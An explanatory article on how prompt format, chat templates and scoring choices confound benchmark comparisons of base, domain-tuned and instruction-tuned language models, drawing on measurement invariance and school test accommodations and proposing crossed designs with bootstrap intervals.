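# Prompt format in comparisons of base, domain-tuned and instruction-tuned language models

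## Three kinds of model and the formats in which they are tested

Prompt format is the arrangement of the text around a test question given to a language model. It includes the instruction at the top, the labels on the answer options, any worked examples, and the markers that separate a user's words from the model's reply. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently when the format changes.

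Prompt format complicates comparisons between models with different training histories, meaning what developers trained each model on and in what order. If a format resembles one model's training text and looks nothing like another's, some of the gap between their scores comes from the format. Evaluators often use a single format throughout. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a testing framework, typically runs models under one fixed prompt. Shah and Chaudhari (2025) found in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* that the choice of prompt can materially change HELM's leaderboards.

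### What training prepares a model for

*Ambient LLMs* (Daras, Papachristou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of building a model. Developers first pretrain it on a corpus that often runs to trillions of tokens. They then do instruction tuning, alignment and reasoning training, often with datasets of only a few thousand carefully chosen examples.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in documents such as web pages and computer code. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. A bare question is an awkward prompt for a base model because, in ordinary documents, a question may be followed by an answer, another question or a change of subject. Ending the prompt with "Answer:" narrows the range of likely continuations, and putting a few solved questions in front narrows it further.

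Instruction tuning uses example conversations. Developers often count only the model's errors in predicting the replies and ignore the user's words, as Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) did with the conversational data in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*. An instruction-tuned model therefore learns what should come after the marker that opens its own turn. Those markers belong to a chat template, a pattern that turns a list of messages into one string of tokens with the roles labelled. Templates differ between models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the example of two chat models, Mistral and Zephyr, which use different formats although they were tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base. "Chat format" therefore refers to a family of formats, and an evaluator who applies each model's own template follows the same rule throughout, but the strings vary. A model's native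 format is the one closest to the format its training prepared it for.

Domain training means further training on text from one field, such as medicine or finance, and it can make a model better suited to either kind of prompt. A developer who trains a base model on medical journals gets a model that still continues documents. Caillaut and colleagues instead started from five models that could already hold a conversation. They trained them on about two million samples, 54.4% of them financial, mixing raw documents with question-and-answer exchanges. They thought this mixture might make the start of a text ambiguous, since either raw prose or a chat could follow, so they left the first 15% of each raw document out of the training loss. In preliminary experiments this made very little difference. An evaluator can't tell a model's native format from the label "domain-tuned" and has to look up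 what the developer started from and what form the new text took.

The label "base" has also become unreliable. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of French-English base models. Even the training data for the Young variant included a tiny fraction of instruction-style data. Its successor, Pepper, was trained on mixes with increasingly high shares of such data, including the training questions of some benchmarks. The added data did not significantly raise Pepper's benchmark scores, so training on instruction data does not guarantee an advantage. But evaluators can no longer assume that a "base" model has not been trained on prompts like those in the test.

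Training can tie a model closely to one format, as an extreme experiment by the same developers shows. They deliberately trained some variants on benchmark test questions. When those questions made up more than 75% of the training mix, the models memorised them, and scores collapsed if the evaluation prompt differed even slightly from the layout used in training.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning steps, often inside a marked block, before giving a final answer. The chat template of OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the institute Ai2, ends by opening such a block. Daras and colleagues, who used it in their tests, explain that every response begins inside the reasoning and the model must close the block before its final answer. A test that takes the first token after the prompt as the answer would record the start of the reasoning instead.

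### One question, four prompts

A multiple-choice question makes these differences concrete. In zero-shot completion format, with no worked example, it is a piece of plain text for the model to continue:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Helium
D. Neon
Answer:
```

The other common versions keep the question and change what stands around it.

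| Format | What the model receives | Where the answer belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot completion | The plain text above | Straight after "Answer:" |
| Few-shot completion | Several solved questions in the same layout, each with its correct letter after "Answer:", then the plain text above | Straight after the last "Answer:" |
| Zero-shot chat | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question with its options, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | At the start of the assistant's turn |
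| Few-shot chat | Each solved question as an earlier user turn and its letter as an earlier assistant turn, then the new question as the latest user turn | At the start of the next assistant turn |

Few-shot examples in plain text establish a pattern for the model to continue, while in a conversation they are presented as the model's own earlier replies, each a single letter. An evaluator can also put all the examples in a single user turn, which makes a fifth version.

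Sometimes the wording changes as well. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) kept the opening instruction identical for all models but gave instruction-tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. For the example above, the base model would get something like "The gas that plants take in during photosynthesis is". Each kind of model then gets a format close to its training, but the two kinds no longer answer exactly the same item.

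### From the model's output to a score

Evaluators make two further choices about what counts as an answer. The first is whether to have the model pick a letter or to score the text of each option as a continuation (cloze scoring). The second is whether to read the answer from token probabilities or from generated text.

When answer options are labelled with letters and scored by probability, the software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and picks the highest. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) used this method on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject categories, with one pass through the model per question and no generated text. The method takes little compute and always yields an answer, but it requires the model to connect each letter with the option beside it, which is a separate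 skill from knowing the subject.

Cloze scoring drops the letters. The prompt holds the question and "Answer:", and the software computes how probable each option's text is as the continuation:

log P(option | prompt) = sum over the option's tokens of log P(token | prompt and the option's earlier tokens)

Scoring each answer option by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities suits a model trained only to continue text, but the method has drawbacks. Each extra token adds a negative term to the sum, so longer options tend to score lower, and evaluators often divide by length. Each option is scored without the others in the prompt. Probability is also split between "carbon dioxide" and equivalent answers that the test does not list, such as "CO2".

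Scoring the answer a model writes out is closer to ordinary use and leaves room for reasoning. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats*, a guide to the research group's open-source testing program, the LM Evaluation Harness, describes two built-in formats that do this. One requires a closing sentence that names the letter of the answer, and the other requires step-by-step reasoning followed by a final answer. The program's letter and cloze formats both use probabilities instead. When generated text is scored, a model that gets the answer right but leaves out the required closing wording can lose the point, and instruction tuning trains models to follow such requirements.

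Scoring can favour models with a particular training history even when another model does the marking. Caillaut and colleagues asked for a company's net operating cash in 2023, using a document that contained two unlabelled figures. Their finance model, trained to be succinct, replied "$5,641", which matched the reference answer, but the judging model gave it 0.20 for faithfulness to the document. The general model it was trained from gave the other figure in a full sentence and scored 1.00. The two replies deserved the same mark because the document did not show which figure was right. Caillaut and colleagues attribute the lower score to the terse style.

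The interface to a model can determine how it is scored. Probability scoring needs an interface that returns the probabilities of given tokens. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the harness supports probability-scored tasks such as MMLU only on completion interfaces, not on chat interfaces that take a list of messages. If a company offers its model only through a chat interface, evaluators have to score generated text. Comparing that model with an open model scored by probabilities then means comparing results from two different scoring methods.

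### What the software does unless told otherwise

Most evaluators do not write these prompts by hand, so software defaults determine much of the format. The LM Evaluation Harness leaves the chat template off by default. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* includes code that warns users if the template is off and the model's name or settings contain "inst" or "chat". The code checks only for those strings, so a conversational model with a plain name, such as Qwen3-8B, runs in completion format without a warning.

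Turning on the chat template changes several things at once. The harness wraps the prompt in the model's role markers and removes the space that normally separates the prompt from the answer, because the template handles the spacing. It also presents few-shot examples as earlier turns of a conversation, which EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* describes as the default when the template is on, though the user can disable it. Ready-made tasks can also change the number of examples. In NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* catalogue, the chat variant of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, applies a template and defaults to zero-shot. Someone who runs a chat model on that variant and a base model on a few-shot version changes both the markers and the number of examples, and cannot tell which affected the score.

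Other software mixes formats within one suite. Daras and colleagues tested their instruction-tuned models with Ai2's olmes, where four of the eight tasks used the chat template and four used plain text. They tested general knowledge (MMLU) with five-shot plain text, scored by probabilities, and instruction following with zero-shot chat. They also had to change a setting that leaves out the token marking the beginning of a document, which olmes does by default and a reader of the prompt would not notice. Every document in Llama 3.1 8B's training data began with that token, and the model produced degenerate output without it.

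Developers have complained about what the harness puts inside the template when the chat switch is on. Caillaut and colleagues argue that the chat version of MMLU-Pro is a completion prompt formatted as a conversation. It keeps "Answer: Let's think step by step" at the end of the user's message, where no user would write it. For Qwen 3 models it also places an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so the model has to do any reasoning outside the block where it learned to reason. They rewrote every task to look like a real conversation. Godey and colleagues found that some tasks lacked native chat support and wrote their own versions.

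The template can also lower scores. Godey and colleagues found that some instruction-tuned models scored better without it on some tasks, and reported the higher score for each model and task. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* left the template out after it lowered the accuracy of all six models in a trial of 200 mathematics questions per model. That sample is small and covers one subject, so the result may not carry over to other tasks, but it is enough to rule out applying the template to every tuned model without testing its effect. The more cautious approach is to run every model both ways, as *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) did with its 30 models.

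### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met a version of this problem long before language models existed. They measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability, through responses to test items, and they need to know whether the items work the same way in different groups. Measurement invariance is the property that they do:

P(response | trait, group) = P(response | trait)

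Measurement invariance means that, once the trait is known, group membership gives no further information about how a person will respond. Zhang and Andersson (2026), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, illustrate it with a reading test. Invariance holds if responses depend only on the pupils' reading comprehension. It fails if pupils from two cohorts with the same comprehension have different chances of answering an item correctly, which is known as differential item functioning. Invariance can still hold when one cohort scores higher because it reads better. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* uses a general definition due to Mellenbergh and states that any effect of the group on the responses must pass through the trait.

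Researchers on human testing have applied this idea to format. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* examines whether a questionnaire on tobacco dependence measures the same thing on a screen as on paper. The groups in that comparison differ in format, whereas language models compared under one prompt share a format and differ in training history. The question for language models is therefore whether two models with equal knowledge are equally likely to answer correctly under that prompt.

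*Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, concludes that nobody can claim invariance for a benchmark like MMLU when developers have fine-tuned the models to different degrees on different data. It accepts that leaderboards can rank systems on a dataset and encourage competition, but objects to treating the ranking as a measurement of an underlying ability. The argument establishes that invariance needs evidence, but whether invariance fails for a particular pair of models, and by how much, has to be tested.

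### A model of the score

A simple equation shows what a constant format can and cannot do. Write the score of model *m* in format *f* as

score(m, f) = ability(m) + format effect(f) + fit(m, f)

Ability is the model's standing on whatever the test measures. The format effect is the amount by which a format makes the test easier or harder for all models alike. Fit is what remains: the extra help or hindrance that this format gives this model. Now test models 1 and 2 in the same format and subtract:

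score(1, f) − score(2, f) = [ability(1) − ability(2)] + [fit(1, f) − fit(2, f)]

The format effect cancels out because it is the same in both scores, but the difference in how well the format fits each model remains. Holding the format constant therefore isolates the difference in ability only if the format fits both models equally well.

A hypothetical example shows the danger. Suppose a base model has an ability of 60 points and an instruction-tuned model 65. Plain text lowers every model's score by 2 points, and chat raises it by 2. Scores also depend on how well the format fits the model. In plain text, this fit adds 3 points to the base model's score and subtracts 3 from the tuned model's. In chat, these fit effects are reversed.

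| | Plain text | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 − 2 + 3 = 61 | 60 + 2 − 3 = 59 | 60 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 65 − 2 − 3 = 60 | 65 + 2 + 3 = 70 | 65 |
| Base minus tuned | +1 | −11 | −5 |

Each column of scores holds the format constant, yet one puts the weaker model ahead and the other more than doubles the true gap. With only one column, an evaluator could not separate ability from fit, because each model's single score combines the two. Testing in a second format reveals the problem. Moving from chat to plain text raises the base model's score by 2 points and lowers the tuned model's by 10. The 12-point difference between these changes is the model-by-format interaction. Ability and the general format effect cancel out, so the interaction measures only fit.

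The average column recovers the true gap only because the invented fits cancel across the two formats. In real data, the average measures ability only over the formats the evaluator included, so a set with five plain-text prompts and one chat prompt would give a different figure. The equation is also an approximation. A model at 95% accuracy cannot gain 10 points, so some interactions in raw accuracy merely reflect the ceiling of the scale.

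Adding more questions to a test does not separate ability from fit. Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and an error that averages to zero over repeated administrations of the same test (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Item Response Theory*, 2021). The three-term equation leaves that error out. Fit is not part of the error, because if the format is the same at every administration, fit recurs with the same sign and becomes part of the "true" score. A test of ten thousand questions in one format can therefore give a very precise estimate of ability plus fit. The choice of format can also change which model ranks first. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Caillaut and colleagues recorded 0.66 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.37 for Qwen3 32B in plain text, but 0.78 and 0.88 in chat.

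## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

The plain-text and chat rankings on HumanEval are both correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone choosing a chat assistant for programmers needs the chat scores, and someone studying how models continue raw code needs the plain-text scores. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to claim before they choose a format. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, makes this decision the first of six stages because stronger claims need more evidence. For example, researchers who use a model to label texts have to show that the labels are accurate, while those who compare a psychological trait across several models may also have to establish measurement invariance.

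### Five claims and the formats they require

Most comparisons of language models support one of five claims, and each claim implies a rule about format.

| Claim | Format rule | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| How the models respond to identical input | Give every model the same text, character for character | Which of two models more often completes the same half-written phishing email? |
| How the models behave as deployed | Give each model the template, standing instructions, tools and settings that its users get | Which of two assistants more often explains how to build a weapon? |
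| The best each model can do | Look for the format that suits each model, with equal effort for each | Could a determined user get working malware out of either model? |
| What each model could do after equal preparation | Give every model the same training or worked examples, then test them all in one format | If an attacker tuned two open models on the same virology data, which would become more useful? |
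| What one training step changed | Test the model before and after the step, both in a format it could already handle and in the format the step taught | Did further training on biology texts add hazardous knowledge? |

When a comparison is meant to show how models respond to identical input, how well the prompt format matches each model's training is part of the finding. A tuned model may complete fewer phishing emails only because bare text was rare in its later training, but the result still describes how it responds to bare text. It does not show that the model is safer in a chat window.

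A claim about behaviour as deployed is about the whole product. If one assistant explains weapons more often than another, the cause may be the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) or the model's training, and the evaluator does not need to separate them to make this claim. The finding holds only while the product stays the same. Lin warns that providers update models silently, and asks researchers to record the version, settings and date of each query.

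To compare the best each model can do, the evaluator puts equal effort into prompting each one and lets the formats differ. Equal effort includes equal room to reason. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, liken an immediate answer to mental arithmetic, and written intermediate steps to working with pen and paper. They cite experiments in which Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model's results on hard mathematics and science questions by letting it generate more reasoning tokens. A failure with little room to reason is therefore weak evidence about the best a model can do. Even a thorough search for prompts gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, because the evaluator may have missed a better prompt.

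Equal preparation matters when one test-taker has practised and the other has not. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over how well people and language models handle sentences with nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had answered zero-shot. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Two models can also be unequally prepared if only one of them saw thousands of multiple-choice questions in training. Train-before-test addresses this by first giving every model the same task-specific training.

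A single round of training can change both a model's ability and how well the test format suits it, so testing in only one format before and after training cannot separate the two effects. Suppose a developer trains a base model on biology questions and answers. Its score on a test of hazardous knowledge then rises by 8 points in question-and-answer format but stays level in plain completion, which the model could already handle. The training has probably made the model better at handling the question-and-answer format without adding much hazardous knowledge. A similar rise in both formats would suggest that the model had gained new knowledge.

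### The case for identical prompts

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied how much sensitivity to other people's beliefs a learner can pick up from the statistics of language. They deliberately gave 41 models from five families the same 192 short stories as prompts. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it, sometimes while the first is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word. Because base and instruction-tuned models received the same text, differences in wording could not explain differences in their answers.

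Using the same prompt for every model also has practical advantages. Other laboratories can easily rerun a single published prompt, whereas researchers who use a separate prompt for each model must record and justify each one. A shared prompt also limits favouritism. Without one, a company can spend weeks on the prompt for its own model, run its rivals on default settings, and tilt the ranking in its favour. The company may still choose a shared prompt that suits its own model, but critics have only that one choice to examine.

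### The case for native prompts

The opposing argument is that giving models identical text does not give them an identical task. For instance, an unfinished sentence suits a base model better than a tuned one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, makes the general point with studies of how different species learn from rewards. Researchers give water or cocaine to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Giving all of them dollars would keep the reward constant but make the comparison invalid, because dollars have no value to rats.

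Firestone also describes a case in image recognition where identical materials led researchers to a wrong conclusion. Ullman and colleagues showed people and neural networks small patches cut from photographs. People recognised the objects almost perfectly until the patches shrank to a critical size, when their accuracy dropped sharply. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that machines recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But the patches had been selected in experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected for the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks did rely on different parts of the image, but the difference in how their accuracy declined came from the choice of patches.

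### Where the two approaches part

Trott and colleagues recognised that their shared prompt might put tuned models at a disadvantage, so they retested the 21 instruction-tuned models with each model's own chat template. They turned the last line of the story into a question and started the model's reply with the same unfinished sentence as before, so that they could still compare the same two words. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain, though the best models did not improve.

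Whether 2.6 points matter depends on the claim. People scored about 82.7% on the task and the best models about 74.5%, so the conclusion that no model in the sample matched people holds with either prompt. The choice of prompt matters more when comparing base with tuned models. The published averages imply that the 20 base models scored about 53%, so the tuned models' lead was about 6 points with the shared prompt and would be about 9 with native prompts. Part of that lead is unrelated to tuning, since one of the families contributed only base models. Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction tuning in a regression that accounted for model size and amount of training data, but that regression used the shared-prompt scores.

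The two approaches therefore differ mainly when the expected gap between models is no larger than the model-by-format interaction. They also differ on whether the text or the task should stay constant. The follow-up by Trott and colleagues suggests a compromise for many comparisons, in which the question's content and the scoring method stay fixed and only the wrapper and phrasing change. It does not suit a claim about identical input, because any change to the text then changes what is being tested.

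### How schools judge test accommodations

Schools have faced the same choice for decades. An accommodation, such as extra time or having the questions read aloud, changes how a student takes a test but not the test's content, as Lovett explains in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*. In *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, Sireci, Li and Scarpati call an accommodated standardized test an oxymoron, but they also explain why schools want one. A student whose first language is Spanish may do worse on a mathematics test in English than on the same test in Spanish, and the difference reflects her command of English.

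Accommodations can also inflate scores, so researchers needed a way to tell a fair one from an unfair advantage. The interaction hypothesis holds that a fair accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and leaves other students' scores alone. Fuchs, Fuchs and Capizzi (2005), in *Identifying Appropriate Test Accommodations for Students With Learning Disabilities*, use a looser standard called differential boost, under which other students may gain too, as long as they gain less:

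differential boost = gain of students with the disability − gain of students without it

Each gain is the score with the accommodation minus the score without it. The formula has the same form as the model-by-format interaction, with students in place of models and the accommodation in place of the change in format.

A few studies fit the strict hypothesis. Abedi and colleagues gave 422 eighth-graders a science test and gave some of them a dictionary that contained only words from the test. Students still learning English scored about 0.38 standard deviations higher with the dictionary, and other students showed no significant difference. But in most of the studies Sireci and colleagues reviewed, all groups gained and the students who needed help gained more. They concluded that the strict hypothesis was "on shaky ground" and proposed accepting an accommodation if the target group gains significantly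 more than other students. They added that if everyone gains, the standard conditions may be too strict for all students.

Even extra time, the most popular accommodation, has a mixed record. Sireci and colleagues found that it helped students with disabilities more than others (a differential boost). Fuchs and colleagues, who focused on learning disabilities, found no differential boost from extra time but found one from reading mathematics tests aloud. Vanchu-Orosco (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, found support for differential boost across accommodations. NCEO's *Extended Time*, a 2026 review by a US centre that studies the testing of students with disabilities, covers 26 studies, of which eleven found a benefit, three had mixed results and twelve found no significant effect. An accommodation that seems right for a group may not help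 it, and a chat template could likewise fail to help a tuned model.

In one mathematics study, simplified English narrowed the gap between students with limited English and other students, but only because the other students did worst on that version. A format that brings a base model level with a tuned one may likewise do so by lowering the tuned model's score, so evaluators should report both scores as well as the gap. Fuchs and colleagues cite a study in which teachers did no better than chance at picking out the students who would benefit from hearing a test read aloud. Evaluators should therefore test their hunches about which prompt suits a model rather than rely on them.

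Some accommodations change what a test measures. Reading the questions aloud doesn't do this to a mathematics test, but it probably does to a reading test. A research summary from NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school assessment, advises against combining scores from tests changed in this way with standard scores. The equivalent for a language model would be adding answer options to a test of whether it can recall a fact unaided.

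### Where the parallel fails

A school has a standard way of giving a test, and an accommodation departs from it. Language models have no such neutral starting point. If base models do relatively better in plain text and tuned models in chat, switching to plain text gives the base models a differential boost and switching to chat gives the tuned models one, so the size of the boost cannot show which format is fair.

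Schools can also establish who needs help without looking at the test scores, for example from a diagnosis of a visual impairment. The equivalent evidence for a model is its training history, but Trott and colleagues note that most providers of closed models do not disclose whether or how they instruction-tuned them. And when the evaluator wants to know what instruction tuning changed, skill at handling requests may be part of the answer, so removing its effect could remove part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

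Test designers also calibrate a school test on a sample from a defined population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores lose their intended meaning outside that population. The models in a typical comparison are not a sample from any agreed population, and several may be derived from the same base model.

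The goals can also differ. Fuchs and colleagues want accommodations to produce "valid, not necessarily optimal, scores", but an evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon wants the optimal score. Models are easier to study than students in one respect. Students may remember a question they have already seen, so many school studies gave different versions to different students. An evaluator can ask the same model the same question in both formats, using a fresh session each time.

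### Task demands and weaker models

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability under study. A young child may understand a story and still fail a question about it because the question is confusing. Firestone describes the underlying distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

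Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each ability they used two methods, one of which they expected to add more demands:

| Ability | Method with lower demands | Method with higher demands |
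|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the probability of the word after the passage | Ask which word is most likely to come next, then measure its probability |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct, with 1 or 2 as the answer |
| Reasoning by analogy with patterns of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Have the model write the answer |
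| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Have the model write the answer |

Hu and Frank call the difference between the two results the demand gap. For tasks scored as right or wrong, they computed it in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for accuracy p, which stretches differences near 0% and 100% and so reduces ceiling effects. The gap was generally smaller in larger models. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not for resisting tempting answers. The Pythia family mostly did not follow the pattern.

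Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested ten saved versions of one model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training. When they measured word prediction directly, it improved quickly and then levelled off. When they asked the model for the next word, its results improved more steadily. An evaluator who only asked the model would conclude that its word prediction was still improving long after it had levelled off. By then, the model was largely getting better at handling the question. The same mistake could make a dangerous ability seem to appear suddenly in a new version of a model.

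A test can have lower demands without covering easier material. In Hu and Frank's example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting a sum in a word problem adds a demand for reading. Removing the word problem gives a purer measure of arithmetic even if the sums stay just as hard.

Hu and Frank's results apply less directly to comparisons between base and tuned models. All 13 of their models were base models, and they treated a method as low in demands partly because it matched what those models were trained to do. For a tuned model, a direct question may be the less demanding method. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a demanding format can exaggerate the gap between a weak base model and a strong one.

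### Whether this reasoning can excuse any failure

If an evaluator can blame every failure on the format, no result will count against a model. Firestone answers with cases where researchers removed the suspected obstacle and the failure remained. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak. Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge relations between shapes in images. The networks could learn whether one shape lay inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Their success on other relations makes it hard to blame this failure on the general set-up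 of the test.

Millière and Rathkopf accept a task demand as an excuse for poor performance only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. An evaluator can check the first condition by changing the format and testing again, but people may disagree about the second. Lewis and Mitchell gave language models letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" and found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If they are right, models with such a tool should recover, which can be tested. But people also have to keep track of positions to solve the puzzle,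 and a critic could fairly call that part of the reasoning. Evaluators can avoid some of this argument by writing down before the test which skills belong to the ability.

Some failures are hard to blame on prompt format. Lin cites a test of false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object in the story was placed on a box instead of in it. The edit changes the facts of the story but not how the model has to answer, and a system that reasons about beliefs should be able to follow the change.

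How hard an evaluator should look for a better format also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Before concluding that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, an evaluator has good reason to try several formats, because a mistaken conclusion could lead a developer to release the model without safeguards. For claims about deployed behaviour, better performance in another format does not excuse a failure. A medical assistant fails its patients if it answers incorrectly in the format they use, even if it would have answered correctly in another.

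## Testing every model in every format

An evaluator who suspects that a format favours one model can give every model the same questions in every format. Statisticians call this a crossed design. It takes more runs than testing in one format, but without it the evaluator cannot calculate the model-by-format interaction.

### Reading the four scores

Suppose an evaluator gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same questions, once in completion format and once in chat format. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers.

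| | Completion | Chat | Gain from chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 58 | 70 | +12 |
| Tuned minus base | −4 | +22 | 26 |

The tuned model trails by 4 points in completion format and leads by 22 in chat format. When each model uses its native format, the tuned model leads by 8 (70 − 62). The interaction is 26 points, which is the difference between the two models' gains from switching to chat, 12 − (−14), or between the tuned model's leads in the two formats, 22 − (−4).

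The 4-point deficit shows how the models compare on bare text, and the 22-point lead shows how they compare in a chat format, which few people would use with a base model. The 8-point lead is the closest to a comparison of each model at its best, provided the evaluator put equal effort into both prompts.

Native formats have a drawback, which the earlier equation for a score makes visible:

score(tuned, chat) − score(base, completion) = [ability(tuned) − ability(base)] + [format effect(chat) − format effect(completion)] + [fit(tuned, chat) − fit(base, completion)]

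Testing models in a shared format removes the general effect of format from the comparison, but testing each in its native format leaves it in. If chat prompts make the questions easier for every model, perhaps because they contain a clearer instruction, a comparison of native scores attributes the gain from the easier prompt to tuning. An evaluator who plans to report only the native scores therefore still has a reason to test each model in the other's format.

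The interaction alone does not reveal which model the format helped or hurt. The same 26 points would appear if the base model scored 62 in both formats and the tuned model gained 26 from chat, so evaluators should publish all four scores. With more than two models or formats, each cell of the table has its own interaction:

interaction(m, f) = score(m, f) − average for model m − average for format f + overall average

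For the base model in completion format, this gives 62 − 55 − 60 + 59.5 = 6.5. In a two-by-two table, all four interactions are the same size, two positive and two negative, so here their sizes add up to 26. A third row could hold a domain-tuned model, such as one trained on medical text.

The design works only if everything else stays the same when the format changes, including the questions, the order of the options, the number of worked examples, the limit on answer length and the marking rule. An evaluator who also wants to test whether worked examples matter must vary their number as a separate factor. Two models, two formats and two numbers of examples require eight runs.

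### Putting an interval on the interaction

A different set of questions would have given a somewhat different interaction. The bootstrap estimates how different by drawing new sets from the questions the evaluator already has:

1. For each question, record the four results as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and calculate d = (tuned in chat − tuned in completion) − (base in chat − base in completion). The average of d over all questions is the interaction.
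2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each question's four results together.
3. Average d over the drawn questions.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

The four results for each question have to be resampled together because a hard question tends to be hard for both models in both formats, and this shared difficulty largely cancels in d. Resampling each column separately would usually make the interval too wide.

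A quick approximation to the margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of d, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the four results on each question were independent, the standard deviation in the invented example would be about 0.97, which gives these intervals:

| Questions | Margin | 95% interval for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±19 points | 7 to 45 |
| 500 | ±8.5 points | 17.5 to 34.5 |
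| 2,000 | ±4.2 points | 21.8 to 30.2 |
| 9,000 | ±2 points | 24 to 28 |

Real intervals are usually narrower because of the shared difficulty, but the margin is still about twice that of a single score because four scores contribute errors. A few hundred questions are enough to detect an interaction of 26 points but not one of 3.

Some tests contain groups of related questions. The false-belief study by Trott and colleagues, for example, has 192 stories, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. These stories carry less information than 192 separate ones would, so an evaluator should resample the 12 scenarios and keep the versions of each together.

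An interval from resampled questions also applies only to the particular models tested. When Trott and colleagues tested whether native prompts helped tuned models, they instead treated their 21 models as the sample. They estimated a gain of about 3 points with a standard error of 1, which supports a claim about tuned models of this kind.

### When a cell is missing

The follow-up by Trott and colleagues covers three of the four combinations of model type and prompt format, because they gave the native question prompts only to the tuned models. Without results for the base models on those prompts, the tuned models' gain of 2.6 points doesn't establish an interaction between model type and format. If the base models would have gained as much from a question, the new format made the task easier for both groups of models. The new prompt also added both the chat template and the question, so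 either could have produced the gain.

Sometimes a model cannot use a format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares how often the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B use certain words when prompted to introspect. Chat prompts made the base model produce gibberish, so the researchers gave it plain text with a short instruction in front and gave the tuned model its chat template. The rate for "experience" was 15% in the base model and 35% in the tuned one, and the rates for "philosophy" were under 9% and 34%. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the template, and suggest giving the base model worked examples in a matching format. They could also have run the tuned model on the plain-text prompts, which would have allowed a comparison in one shared format.

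An evaluator should report a cell like this as unusable. Entering a score near zero would produce a very large interaction between model and format, but only because the base model had never learned the role markers.

### Two studies in which the order mostly held

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the largest of these crossed studies by number of models. It compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Each prompt gave the rules and history of the game and ended in an unfinished line of structured data for the model to complete. The researchers compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, such as "accept" and "reject". A model won its pair if its predictions correlated better with the human decisions.

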